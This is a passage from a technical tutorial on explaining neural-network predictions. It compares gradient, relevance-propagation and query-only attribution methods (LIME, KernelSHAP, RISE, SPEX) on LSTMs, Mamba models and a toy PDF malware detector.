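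Occlusion needs only two queries to show that setting this unit's first input to zero drops the output from 0.995 to 0. Integrated gradients should work in theory but fails in practice, because almost all of the change happens while the first input is extremely close to zero. A sum over 300 evenly spaced points would miss that change, though the completeness check would reveal the error.

### Evidence from trained LSTMs

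To find out whether real training produces such networks, Ismail and colleagues built datasets in which every sample has 100 features at 100 time steps. The values are random noise with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, except inside a box of chosen features and time steps. There they added 1 to every value in one class and subtracted 1 in the other. They trained LSTMs to tell the classes apart and compared each saliency map R with the sample x by a weighted overlap:

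overlap = Σ min(|x_i|, R_i) / Σ max(|x_i|, R_i).

| Network | Early signal (steps 0–30) | Middle signal (30–70) | Late signal (70–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard LSTM | 0.000 (accuracy 53.4%) | 0.000 (98.6%) | 0.019 (100%) |
| LSTM with max pooling over time | 0.002 (99.9%) | 0.001 (100%) | 0.002 (100%) |
| LSTM with input-cell attention | 0.103 (100%) | 0.124 (100%) | 0.110 (100%) |

The standard LSTM's poor early result tells us almost nothing about saliency, because the network's accuracy was 53.4 per cent on two classes, which is close to guessing. It hadn't learned to use the early signal, so no accurate explanation could have pointed to it. The same objection applies to several of the paper's other datasets, such as one in which the position of the box varies from sample to sample and the LSTM's accuracy is 49.1 per cent.

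When the signal is in the middle of the sequence, the last 30 steps contain only noise. The LSTM still classifies 98.6 per cent of these samples correctly, so it must be using that signal. But its saliency map for one of these samples highlights only the last few steps.

The overlap numbers are hard to interpret. The sums include the noise outside the box, so even a perfect map would score below 1. The signal is also so redundant that ten values from the box are enough to classify about 99.9 per cent of samples. An accurate map of a network that used only those ten values would have ten bright spots and a very low overlap.

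The max-pooling variant takes each hidden unit's largest value over all time steps, which gives every step a short route to the output. Its overlap is still close to zero, even for late signals, so distance in time can't be the whole explanation. One likely reason for the low overlap is that the gradient goes back only to the step where each maximum occurred.

A second experiment avoids this problem by removing features from the input. Ismail and colleagues trained an LSTM to recognise which task a person was performing from brain scans. Each recording had a period of activity followed by rest, and models trained on the rest period alone did no better than chance. Yet more than 70 per cent of the features that the LSTM's saliency ranking placed in the top tenth came from the rest period.

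Removing the tenth of features that a standard LSTM's own gradients ranked highest reduced its accuracy by 2 per cent. Removing the features that a redesigned network ranked highest reduced the same LSTM's accuracy by 6 per cent, so the LSTM was relying on features that its own gradients ranked too low.

### Changing the network or its training

The redesigned network is the one with input-cell attention in the last row of the table. At every step t, it gives the LSTM cell a weighted mixture of all the inputs so far:

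A_t = softmax(W_2·tanh(W_1·X_tᵀ)), M_t = A_t·X_t.

Here X_t stacks the inputs from step 1 to step t, and the softmax turns each row of A_t into positive weights that sum to 1. The cell takes M_t as input instead of x_t. The last step uses the first input directly, so the gradient no longer has to pass through every state in between. When Ismail and colleagues added this attention to only the last ten steps, saliency lasted longer than in a standard LSTM but still vanished eventually.

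Another option is to keep the LSTM and change how it learns. Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021), in *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, compute the gradient for each training sample, replace the k features with the smallest gradients by random values from the features' usual range, and run the network on both versions. Training then minimises

loss = classification error + λ·D_KL(f(x) ‖ f(x̃)),

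where x̃ is the masked sample and D_KL measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The second term penalises a network whose output changes when features with low gradients change, so over time a low gradient becomes a more reliable sign that a feature doesn't matter.

They repeated the test with early, middle and late signals. With ordinary training, an LSTM's maps were better the later the signal came. This bias toward later signals disappeared with saliency-guided training.

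The maps were still not good in general, so removing the time bias evidently left other faults in place. On a benchmark of ten synthetic datasets, the precision of the LSTM's gradient scores was 0.113 below that of random scores after ordinary training and 0.119 below after saliency-guided training. For integrated gradients, the gap shrank from 0.083 to 0.024.

The same benchmark has some of the best support for the claim that gradient methods suit CNNs better. With ordinary training, integrated gradients scored 0.233 above random on a temporal convolutional network, a CNN for sequences. But it also scored 0.188 above random on an LSTM with input-cell attention, which is still a recurrent network, so most of the difference came from the shorter path to the inputs.

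Both remedies require training a new network. An analyst who has to explain a malware detector already in use can't apply either, and an explanation of the new network wouldn't necessarily hold for the original.

### Passing relevance through gates

Layer-wise relevance propagation can be applied to an existing LSTM once there is a rule for its gates. The epsilon rule handles the weighted sums. At a gate, the network multiplies a signal s by a gate value g, and the question is how to divide the relevance R of the product between them. Arras and colleagues compare four answers:

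```
signal-take-all    R_g = 0                      R_s = R
proportional       R_g = R·g/(g + s)            R_s = R·s/(g + s)
absolute           R_g = R·|g|/(|g| + |s|)      R_s = R·|s|/(|g| + |s|)
half               R_g = R/2                    R_s = R/2
```

The proportional rule divides by the sum of the gate and the signal, even though the network multiplies them. If a gate at 0.9 lets through a signal of −0.8, the sum is 0.1, so the gate receives 9R and the signal −8R. These scores still add up to R, but two large scores of opposite sign now travel back through the network. The absolute rule avoids this problem, but it gives a wide-open gate most of R whenever the signal is small.

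Signal-take-all treats the gate as controlling how much information flows without being part of that information. Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues also give it a mathematical justification. The product σ(z_g)·tanh(z_s) is zero only when the signal is zero, because a logistic gate never closes completely. The nearest point with zero output therefore has the same gate value and zero signal. Moving from that point to the actual input changes only the signal, so the signal gets all the credit.

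Contextual decomposition, which Murdoch and colleagues introduced in 2018 for LSTMs, works forwards instead. The user picks a word or phrase, and the method splits every hidden state into two parts,

h_t = β_t + γ_t,

where β_t comes from the chosen words and γ_t from everything else. Weighted sums split exactly. The gates and tanh functions don't, so the method replaces them with linear approximations. If the output layer computes w·h_T plus a bias, the score of the chosen words is w·β_T. This gives a phrase its own score, but scoring every word of a sentence takes one run per word, whereas relevance propagation needs only one forward and one backward pass.

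### Adding and subtracting two numbers

Nobody can look up the correct attribution for a film review, so Arras and colleagues set LSTMs a task simple enough to have one. Each sequence has two features per step. The first holds two numbers at random positions and zeros everywhere else, and the second holds irrelevant numbers at all the other positions. A short sequence might look like this:

```
first feature     0     0    0.7    0     0    0.6    0
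second feature   0.8   0.5    0    0.9   0.6    0    0.7
```

Arras and colleagues trained 50 LSTMs to add the two numbers in the first row, giving 1.3 here, and another 50 to subtract the second from the first, giving 0.1. The correct scores are 0.7 and 0.6 for addition and 0.7 and −0.6 for subtraction, with zero for every other step. Each LSTM had one hidden unit and 17 trainable parameters, and all had very small errors. They tested the explanations on 2,500 sequences of 13 or 14 steps.

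The table gives the correlation between each score and the true number, along with the share of all attribution that fell on the two relevant steps. All values are averages in per cent. A perfect method would get 100, 100 and 100 for addition and 100, −100 and 100 for subtraction.

| Method | Addition: first number | Second number | Share on the two steps | Subtraction: first number | Second number | Share on the two steps |
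|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.7 | 97.9 | −98.8 | 98.3 |
| Occlusion | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 99.0 | −69.0 | 25.4 |
| LRP, signal-take-all | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.5 | −99.3 | 99.3 |
| LRP, proportional | 0.8 | 10.1 | 18.1 | 3.1 | −8.4 | 15.0 |
| LRP, absolute | 7.0 | 12.4 | 18.0 | 1.2 | −23.0 | 15.1 |
| LRP, half | 29.0 | 51.5 | 54.1 | 7.7 | −28.9 | 42.3 |
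| Contextual decomposition | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | −25.9 | −50.0 | 49.4 |

The proportional, absolute and half rules fail even at addition. Occlusion and contextual decomposition work for addition but fail at subtraction. Only gradient × input and signal-take-all work for both. Arras and colleagues suspect that contextual decomposition fails because saturated gates make its linear approximations inaccurate.

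Occlusion's failure matters more here because occlusion is the only black-box method in the table. Addition doesn't depend on order, so an LSTM can solve it by keeping a running total, and removing a number takes it out of the total. For subtraction, the network has to use its gates to track which number came first. Arras and colleagues suggest that occlusion fails because every training sequence contained two relevant numbers, so a sequence with only one is unlike anything in the training data.

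That explanation must be incomplete, because about 75 per cent of occlusion's attribution fell on steps with irrelevant numbers, and removing one of those leaves both relevant numbers in place. The zero baseline is probably another cause. In the training data, exactly one of the two features is non-zero at every step. Occlusion sets both to zero, which creates a step unlike any in training, and gates that track order may respond to it unpredictably. The scores correctly measure how the output changed, but part of that change comes from the unfamiliar input.

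A method that uses only queries can't avoid this by being more precise. Its replacements must look like normal data, such as another irrelevant number in place of 0.8.

The test is also limited because its answer is a linear function of the inputs, which favours gradient × input. Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues report that signal-take-all performs worse on the same arithmetic when the LSTM has more memory cells, possibly because the network then stores some of the numbers in its gates.

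They also used a simple game to show that signal-take-all can miss a crucial event. An agent collects coins, but the coins count only after it has picked up a money bag. They trained an LSTM to predict the final reward, and it used the money bag to open an input gate that let it count coins. Signal-take-all assigns no relevance to gates, so it assigned all the relevance to the coins and none to the bag.

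The proportional and half rules did find the bag. The LSTM in this experiment used a modified cell whose signals are always positive, so the proportional rule can't produce the blow-up described above. The best rule therefore depends on how a network uses its gates, which the analyst may not know in advance.

### Removing words from film reviews

On a language task, occlusion does much better. Arras and colleagues used a bidirectional LSTM, which reads a sentence in both directions, to classify sentences from film reviews into five levels from very negative to very positive. It got 46.3 per cent right. They then removed up to three words from each of 1,849 sentences, in order of the words' scores, and measured the effect on accuracy.

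For sentences the network had classified correctly, they first removed the words that counted most towards the true class. They scaled the results so that removing random words scores 0 and removing words by their occlusion scores, computed from probabilities, scores 100. Signal-take-all scored 97, occlusion computed from raw scores 96, contextual decomposition 92, gradient × input 66 and the plain gradient 35. The proportional rule scored 15, and the absolute and half rules were no better than removing random words.

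For misclassified sentences, they removed words starting with those ranked as counting most against the true class, and checked whether this corrected the mistake. Scores are again scaled so that occlusion with probabilities gets 100. Next came occlusion with raw scores at 50 and signal-take-all at 49. The plain gradient scored −18 because squaring the slopes removes their sign, so the words at the bottom of its ranking are mostly unimportant rather than misleading.

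Occlusion has a built-in advantage in this test because it ranks words by nearly the same operation the test performs. The result still shows that the failure on subtraction doesn't necessarily carry over to other tasks. A sentence with a word missing is usually close to other sentences in the training data, so the network's response to it is more meaningful.

The choice of gate rule also affects how we should read earlier comparisons. Ancona and colleagues found that layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT performed badly on LSTMs, but Arras and colleagues point out that that study used ordinary gradients at the multiplications, so the total relevance was not preserved. Poerner and colleagues combined DeepLIFT's Rescale rule with signal-take-all, and the combination performed as well as relevance propagation. Integrated gradients did worse than contextual decomposition in one earlier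 study and relevance propagation in another.

### State-space models

Selective state-space models such as Mamba combine recurrence with multiplication in a new way. Their update is

h_t = A_t·h_{t−1} + B_t·x_t, y_t = C_t·h_t,

and the coefficients A_t, B_t and C_t all depend on the input. If we write out the recurrence, the weight of an earlier input x_s in the output y_t is C_t·A_t·A_{t−1}·…·A_{s+1}·B_s, so the A coefficients do the job of the forget gates. Some researchers treat these weights as a form of attention and use them as explanations. They leave out how the coefficients themselves depend on the input.

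Gradient × input works very badly on these models. In *MambaLRP*, Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024) checked where the scores stop adding up to the output and found three sources of error. The clearest is a gate that multiplies two functions of the same input. If one is 3x and the other 2x, the output at x = 1 is 6 but the slope is 12, so gradient × input gives a score of 12, twice the output. The other two sources, the SiLU activation function, x·σ(x), and the input-dependent coefficients, cause a similar problem.

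MambaLRP treats σ(x) in the activation function and A_t, B_t and C_t in the recurrence as constants during the backward pass. At the output gate, it gives each of the two factors half the credit. It then computes gradient × input as usual, so an explanation takes one forward and one backward pass.

Fixing the coefficients, like signal-take-all, gives no credit to whatever controls the flow. The output gate uses the half rule, which failed on LSTMs. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found that it worked better here than giving all the credit to one side. This makes sense if both sides of Mamba's gate carry information about the input, whereas an LSTM gate mostly controls how much of the signal passes through.

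To test the scores, they removed features in two orders, from highest score to lowest and from lowest to highest. They tracked the raw score of the predicted class in each case and took the difference between the areas under the two curves. On Vision Mamba, a version of Mamba for images, random scores got −0.001, gradient × input −0.018, integrated gradients 1.217, the better of two attention-based methods 2.676, and MambaLRP 4.715. MambaLRP also came first on four text datasets with each of three sizes of Mamba. Its result on images fell to 0.144 without the fixed coefficients but stayed above 4 when either of the other two corrections was dropped.

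Explanations of these models can assign relevance to early inputs. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues hid a passkey among repeated filler sentences, at eleven depths and in texts of three lengths, and asked a Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters to retrieve it. The tokens (words or pieces of words) that MambaLRP scored highest matched the position of the passkey. In a second test, a smaller Mamba continued texts of up to 8,192 tokens. Most of the relevance was on the last few tokens, but some relevant tokens were much further back, such as earlier dates that helped the model complete the year of an album's release.

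MambaLRP can still miss an input that matters mainly because it changes the coefficients, much as signal-take-all missed the money bag. Kakati and Puhan (2026), in *MambaLIFT*, address this for VMamba, an image model that scans a picture in four directions. Like DeepLIFT, their method explains the change from a baseline. For a product y = g·s, with g′ and s′ as the baseline values, the gate receives

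R_g = s′·(g − g′) + ½·(g − g′)·(s − s′),

and the signal receives the same expression with g and s swapped. Suppose a gate rises from 0.1 to 0.9 while its signal rises from 0 to 1. The product rises by 0.9, of which the gate gets 0.4 and the signal 0.5. Signal-take-all would give the gate nothing.

In a preprint not yet peer reviewed, Kakati and Puhan compared the methods on 1,000 images they had not used for tuning. When they replaced pixels with the average colour, MambaLIFT beat MambaLRP and integrated gradients on both sizes of VMamba. When they blurred the pixels instead, MambaLIFT did only about as well as MambaLRP. Its advantage therefore depends on how one removes pixels, the same problem that occlusion had with zeros. *READ*, a 2026 paper on VideoMamba, extends attribution for selective scans to video.

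MambaLIFT's scores add up almost exactly to the change in the output, but Kakati and Puhan warn against taking this as proof that the scores are correct. When they deliberately put a wrong derivative into their code, the scores still added up. MambaLIFT's breakdown by mechanism also doesn't predict the effect of intervening on one of the mechanisms.

These methods need the model's internals as well. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues acknowledge that MambaLRP is unavailable when a company keeps its gradients private.

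## How do LIME and KernelSHAP explain a prediction from queries alone?

Testing every group of features would reveal the overlaps that single-feature occlusion misses, but even 20 features form about a million groups. LIME and KernelSHAP test only a random sample of them. They query the model on copies of the input that each lack one of the sampled groups, then use linear regression to estimate how much each feature contributed. Both methods need only the model's outputs, so the same code can explain an MLP, an LSTM or a Mamba model, even if the owner keeps the gradients private.

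### LIME step by step

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which stands for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. To explain a prediction f(x), one goes through six steps:

1. Choose d units that a person can understand, such as the words of a text or the superpixels of a picture (patches of similar pixels). The original input is a row of d ones, since every unit is present.
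2. Draw a perturbation z′, a row of ones and zeros. Ribeiro and colleagues first pick at random how many units to keep, then which ones.
3. Turn z′ back into a real input z, for example by deleting the missing words or greying out the missing patches, and query the model for f(z).
4. Give the sample a weight that shrinks with its distance D from the original, π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²). The number σ is the kernel width.
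5. After N queries, fit a linear model g(z′) = w_0 + w_1·z′_1 + … + w_d·z′_d by minimising Σ π(z)·(f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g).
6. Read the coefficient w_i as the score of unit i.

The linear model g is the local surrogate. The term Ω(g) penalises complexity, and Ribeiro and colleagues make it infinite for any surrogate with more than K non-zero coefficients, so that the user gets a short list of units. Finding the best K units exactly would take too long, so they choose K units with the lasso, a form of regression that pushes weak coefficients to zero, and then fit the coefficients of those units by least squares.

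With 5,000 samples, LIME took under three seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction from a random forest of 1,000 trees. Explaining one prediction of a large image network took about ten minutes.

LIME can show a user that a classifier relies on irrelevant words. In one example from the LIME paper, a classifier sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "atheism" and got 94 per cent of unseen posts right. LIME's explanation of one prediction gave high scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. The word "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training posts, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism class. The classifier had learned a quirk of the dataset that its accuracy did not reveal.

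The choice of units limits what an explanation can contain. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that if a model calls sepia-toned pictures "retro", no set of present and absent patches can express the reason. A similar limit applies to security data. Warnecke and colleagues describe the method as setting random entries of the feature vector to zero, which has the same weakness as using a zero baseline. If a detector flags a PDF because it lacks an author's name, the explanation will leave that out.

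For tables of continuous measurements, the standard LIME software splits the range of each feature into four bins with equal shares of the training data (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020, *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*). A unit is "on" if the value lies in the same bin as the original and "off" otherwise. The score therefore applies to a range, such as "feature 3 is between 1.5 and 7.8". Apart from sampling noise, two inputs in the same bins always get the same explanation, even if the model gives them different predictions.

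### The example network and the kernel width

The toy PDF detector, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2) + 0.5·x3, has only eight possible inputs, so we can query all of them. If we weight them equally, each feature's coefficient is the average output with the feature minus the average output without it. For the script, that is 1.25 − 0.75 = 0.5. The coefficients for the action on opening and the fonts are also 0.5, and the intercept is 0.25.

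LIME therefore assigns credit to the script and the action on opening, which the plain gradient and single-feature occlusion both missed. It also handles the case where integrated gradients failed, a unit that computes ReLU(x1 − 2·x2), where x1 is a script and x2 is a trusted signature. With four equally weighted queries, LIME scores the script at 0.5 and the signature at −0.5.

The surrogate doesn't fit the model exactly, though, because no linear function can reproduce an "or". It is off by 0.25 at all eight points. At (1, 1, 1), for example, it predicts 0.25 + 3 × 0.5 = 1.75, while the model returns 1.5.

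If D² is the number of removed features, the kernel multiplies a sample's weight by r = exp(−1/σ²) for each removal. In the weighted regression, the script and the action on opening each have a coefficient of r/(1 + r), while the fonts stay at 0.5.

| Kernel width σ | Weight with one feature removed | Weight with all three removed | Script | Action on opening | Odd fonts | Surrogate's prediction at (1, 1, 1) |
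|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.75 |
| 2.12 | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 1.70 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 1.57 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.000006 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 1.50 |

With a narrow kernel, all samples except the original and the copies with one feature removed have little weight, so LIME becomes single-feature occlusion and misses the same effects. But the surrogate's prediction for the explained file gets closer to the model's. A user who tuned the kernel width until the two predictions matched would get the worst explanation in the table.

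The second row uses the LIME software's default width for tabular data. Garreau and von Luxburg give it as ν = √(0.75·d), in a kernel that divides by 2ν² instead of σ². A sample in which every feature has changed therefore has a weight of exp(−2/3), or about half the original's weight, however many features there are. This makes the explanation only weakly local at the default setting. They still recommend a wide kernel because the coefficients are less erratic there. For a nonlinear model trained on wine data, they found a coefficient that changed sign as the width varied.

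LIME can give a misleading explanation even of a linear model. *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) studies a version of LIME that weights samples by their actual distance from the input. For f(x) = 10·x1 − 10·x2 with eight additional unused features, a kernel width of 1 gave coefficients of about 11.4 for x1, −4.1 for x2, and nearly zero for the rest. LIME found the right features and signs but made x1 look nearly three times as important as x2, though their true coefficients are equal in size. At a width of 0.53, x2 disappeared from the explanation.

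Garreau and von Luxburg proved in their second analysis that the width no longer affects a linear model's coefficients under the default weights. The number of bins does affect them. Suppose a feature's values are spread evenly from −10 to 10, the input lies just above zero, and the model multiplies the feature by λ. With four bins, the input's bin has a mean of 2.5 and the other three average about −0.8, so the coefficient is 3.3·λ. With five bins, the input falls in the middle bin, which has a mean of 0. The other four also average 0, so the coefficient is zero however large λ is.

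They also state that all coefficients tend to zero as the kernel narrows, but this can't be true of an exact fit, because their formula for linear models doesn't contain the kernel width and the fonts' coefficients stay at 0.5 in the table above. In practice, the software adds a small penalty that pulls coefficients towards zero, and this penalty dominates the fit once the weights become tiny.

### Smoothed gradients from queries

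For continuous inputs, there is a version of LIME whose result is a kind of gradient. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, drop the on-off units and the kernel. They add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the input, query the noisy copies a, and fit an ordinary linear regression. With enough samples, the coefficient of feature i is

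w_i = cov(f(a), a_i)/σ²,

the textbook formula for a regression slope. They prove that this equals the average of ∂f/∂x_i over the same noisy copies, which is the explanation that SmoothGrad computes from the model's gradients. So a user without gradients can still get SmoothGrad's answer.

The noise has the same role as the kernel width. On the toy detector, the slope for the script is 1 wherever x1 + x2 is below 1 and 0 elsewhere, so its smoothed gradient is the probability that noise pushes the sum from 2 to below 1. That probability is practically zero for σ = 0.1, about 0.08 for σ = 0.5 and 0.24 for σ = 1. (As with SmoothGrad, the noise suits sensor readings better than yes-or-no properties.)

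More noise also makes explanations more stable. Agarwal and colleagues show that when an input moves by some distance, its explanation moves by at most G/(2σ) times that distance, where G is the model's steepest slope and σ is the noise level.

Explaining a prediction without gradients takes more samples. In their bounds, the number of samples SmoothGrad needs grows with the logarithm of the number of features d, while the regression needs a further factor of d. This is plausible, since one gradient contains d slopes and one query returns a single number. But the bounds only give a sufficient number of samples. In experiments, both methods needed far fewer, and SmoothGrad still converged faster.

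LIME's coefficients for images are similarly related to gradients. For smooth models, they resemble integrated gradients summed over each superpixel, according to *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021).

### Shapley values and the KernelSHAP weights

The choice of LIME's kernel is arbitrary, and the toy example shows how much the explanation depends on it. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) instead derived the weights from three requirements: the scores add up to the prediction, absent features score zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. Only the Shapley values meet all three, though critics dispute that these requirements make for a good explanation.

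Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Write v(S) for the model's output when only the features in the set S are present. Such a set is called a coalition. The score of feature i is

φ_i = Σ_S [|S|!·(d − |S| − 1)!/d!]·(v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)),

where the sum runs over all coalitions that don't contain i. The factor in square brackets is the chance that exactly the features in S come before i when all d features arrive in random order. So φ_i is the average change in the output when feature i arrives.

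For the script in the toy detector, four coalitions matter:

| Features already present | Factor | Change when the script arrives |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1 |
| Action on opening | 1/6 | 0 |
| Fonts | 1/6 | 1 |
| Action on opening and fonts | 1/3 | 0 |

The script's score is 1/3 + 1/6 = 0.5. The action on opening gets 0.5 by symmetry, and the fonts get 0.5 because they always add that much.

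Lundberg and Lee proved that a weighted linear regression gives the same numbers, provided that a coalition of size s has the weight

π(s) = (d − 1)/(C(d, s)·s·(d − s)),

where C(d, s) is the number of coalitions of that size. KernelSHAP is LIME with this kernel and no complexity penalty. For s = 0 and s = d, the formula divides by zero, so the weight is infinite and the surrogate has to match the model exactly at those two points. This gives two constraints:

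```
intercept               φ_0 = f(everything absent)
sum of the scores       φ_1 + … + φ_d = f(x) − f(everything absent)
```

In the toy example, all six remaining coalitions have a weight of 1/3. The first constraint sets the intercept to 0, and the second makes the scores sum to 1.5. If the script and the action on opening each get a score of a, the fonts get 1.5 − 2a. The squared error is smallest at a = 0.5, so all three scores are 0.5. The equally weighted LIME fit has the same coefficients, but its surrogate predicts 1.75 instead of 1.5.

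The kernel differs greatly from LIME's when there are more features. With 20 features, a coalition of one has about 49,000 times the weight of a particular coalition of ten, and the same weight as a coalition of 19. KernelSHAP weights copies with almost nothing left as heavily as copies that are almost intact because a feature's contribution shows most clearly when it is added first or last. It explains how the model's output changes from the empty input to the full one, rather than how the model behaves near the full one.

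KernelSHAP doesn't need a single fixed input as its baseline. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the model's expected output given the features in S. They simplify this by assuming that the features are independent, so one can fill in the features outside S with values from other data and average the outputs. If the model is also linear, one can fill them in with their average values and estimate v(S) with a single query.

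Suppose 80 per cent of ordinary PDF files have odd fonts. Using ordinary files as the baseline instead of an empty one lowers the fonts' score from 0.5 to 0.5 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.1. Averaging over 100 background files also multiplies the number of queries by 100, so 2,000 coalitions require 200,000 queries. Sequences need their own method of choosing replacement values, because a plausible value for one step depends on its neighbours.

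### RISE, the version without regression

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, leave out the surrogate. They multiply a picture by random masks M_1, …, M_N, query the model on each masked picture, and average the masks, with the model's score as the weight:

S(λ) = (1/(E[M]·N))·Σ_k f(x ⊙ M_k)·M_k(λ).

Here λ is a pixel, and E[M] is the average mask value. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) restates this as the model's mean prediction when the pixel is present.

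On the toy detector, with each feature present half the time, all three features have a RISE score of 1.25. This score is hard to interpret on its own because a feature with no effect would score 1, the average of all outputs, rather than 0. Subtracting the average leaves 0.25, which is half the coefficient from the equally weighted LIME fit. In general, when each feature is present with probability 0.5, RISE ranks features exactly as that fit does.

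Masking each pixel of a 224 by 224 picture independently would allow 2^50,176 masks. Petsiuk and colleagues instead switch the cells of a 7 by 7 grid on or off, enlarge the grid to the picture's size with smooth transitions, and shift it by a random amount. This hides neighbouring pixels together, but unlike LIME's superpixels, the patches are not fixed in advance. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for one network and 8,000 for another, and some maps still contained background noise from the sampling.

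The method needs only one number per query, and the user can choose how to compute it. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020) used this to explain object detectors, which return a list of boxes and labels. The score for each masked picture was the similarity, in position and label, between the box being explained and the detector's closest match. The method can also be applied to an object the detector missed, where a gradient method has no output to start from. With 5,000 masks, an explanation took 70 seconds for one detector and 170 for another on a data-centre graphics card.

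### When the model returns only labels

LIME can also work with labels. Ribeiro and colleagues allow f(x) to be a yes-or-no indicator, which the regression treats as 1 or 0. The indicator's gradient would be useless because its value is constant almost everywhere and changes only in jumps, but averaging over many perturbed copies can still show which features make the label "malicious" more common.

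The explanation then depends on the threshold. When the toy detector flags a file as malicious for scoring above 0.75, KernelSHAP gives the script and the action on opening 0.5 each and the fonts 0. If the owner raises the threshold to 1.25, the detector flags a file only if it has odd fonts and one of the other two features. The fonts now get 2/3 and the other two features 1/6 each. The least important feature has become the most important, although the network hasn't changed. Each explanation is correct for its threshold, but an auditor who sees only labels shouldn't read either as a description of the underlying score.

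Many queries are also wasted when the model returns only labels. If one perturbed copy in 100 changes the label, 5,000 queries yield about 50 changes, and the regression can learn only from those. With a narrow kernel, there may be no changes close enough to the original input to count. At the threshold of 0.75, for example, no single removal changes the toy detector's label, so all three scores go to zero as the kernel narrows.

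### Sampling error

Computing exact Shapley values for d features requires the model's output for all 2^d coalitions. For 20 features, that is 1,048,576 queries, or 29 hours at a tenth of a second each. LIME's 5,000 queries would take about eight minutes. Scores computed from a smaller random sample vary, so two runs on the same input can rank the features differently.

The rate at which the error shrinks is clearest for KernelSHAP. The method draws coalitions with probabilities proportional to their weights, then fits an unweighted regression under the two constraints (Covert and Lee, 2020, *Improving KernelSHAP*). Covert and Lee compared it with their own version, whose variance they proved falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of samples. Halving the typical error therefore takes four times as many queries. The original KernelSHAP's variance seems to fall at the same rate.

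Covert and Lee's version calculates exactly how often each pair of features appears together in a coalition, whereas the original estimates this from the sample. The exact calculation removes any bias, but when both versions explained a prediction from census data 250 times, the original had almost no bias and much lower variance, so Covert and Lee recommend the original. They also show how to estimate the remaining uncertainty during a run, so the user can stop once the scores are precise enough.

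Covert and Lee suggest improving the estimates, with little extra computation, by querying each coalition together with its complement, all the other features. In the toy example, the model returns 1 for the script alone, which would give the script a score of 1. It returns 1.5 for the complement, the action on opening plus the fonts. That is already the total, so the script would score 0. Fitting both results gives 0.5, the correct value. Covert and Lee could guarantee a gain in overall precision only for models that meet a certain condition. *Shapley Values* (2025) also proves that pairing helps, and in its example 256 samples were enough for very accurate estimates on average.

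For LIME, the kernel width affects the sampling error too. Suppose there are 20 units, each sample keeps every unit with probability 0.5, and σ = 1 as in the third row of the table above. Most samples then lack about ten units and have almost no weight. By the usual formula for weighted samples, 5,000 queries are worth only about 100 equally weighted ones. *GLIME* (2023) proves an upper bound on the number of samples needed for this kind of sampling, and the bound contains the factor e^(4/σ²). Narrowing the kernel from 1 to 0.5 multiplies that factor by about 160,000. The bound is far too pessimistic to use for planning, but narrower kernels do need more samples. A user who wants a more local explanation has to make more queries or draw the samples closer to the input, as Agarwal and colleagues do.

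### Fewer queries, and interactions in language models

Research since 2025 has improved the choice of coalitions and the guarantees. *Adalina* (2026) gives upper bounds for unbiased variants of KernelSHAP that grow as d·log d/ε², where d is the number of features and ε is the error allowed over all scores together. If the other quantities stay fixed, going from 20 features to the 135 of Mimicus+ multiplies these bounds by 11, while the number of coalitions grows by a factor of 2^115.

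The bounds depend on how coalitions are sampled. With d features, KernelSHAP picks a coalition of size s with probability proportional to 1/(s·(d − s)), which favours very small and very large coalitions. In *Adalina*'s framework, the optimal probability is proportional to the square root of this expression, so medium-sized coalitions come up more often. On one specially constructed function, a modified unbiased variant can do worse by a factor of √d (about 12 for 135 features) than a variant that samples by leverage scores, which measure how much each sample can influence a regression.

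Other recent methods look for interactions, which a list of single scores hides. The toy detector's three scores of 0.5 don't reveal that the script and the action on opening can replace each other, while the fonts act alone. To capture this, one can write the output as a sum of terms for groups of features. Let c_i be 1 if feature i is absent and −1 if it is present. Then

f = 1 − 0.25·c1 − 0.25·c2 − 0.25·c3 − 0.25·c1·c2.

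This is the Fourier transform for yes-or-no inputs, also called the Hadamard transform. The last term is the interaction. Only five of the eight possible terms are non-zero, and they determine the Shapley values. Each term with an odd number of features contributes −2 times its coefficient, split equally among those features, and terms with an even number contribute nothing. The script computes −2 × (−0.25) = 0.5, as before.

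*SPEX* (2025) applies this idea to large language models, where the features are parts of a prompt. It assumes that only a few of the 2^d terms are large and uses a sparse transform, an algorithm that finds those terms without querying every combination. It can work through an interface that returns only a number for each masked prompt, such as the probability of a particular answer. According to *ProxySPEX* (2025), a follow-up aimed at greater efficiency, SPEX was the first robust method of this kind to reach around 1,000 features. An earlier framework for computing interaction scores handled up to about 20.

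*SPEX* uses Fourier terms partly because they tolerate noise. Each Fourier coefficient is an average, so errors in the outputs tend to cancel. The more obvious way to describe an interaction is an "and" term, which is active only when all its features are present. But computing one for ten features requires adding and subtracting 1,024 outputs, so independent errors make the result 32 times as noisy as a single query.

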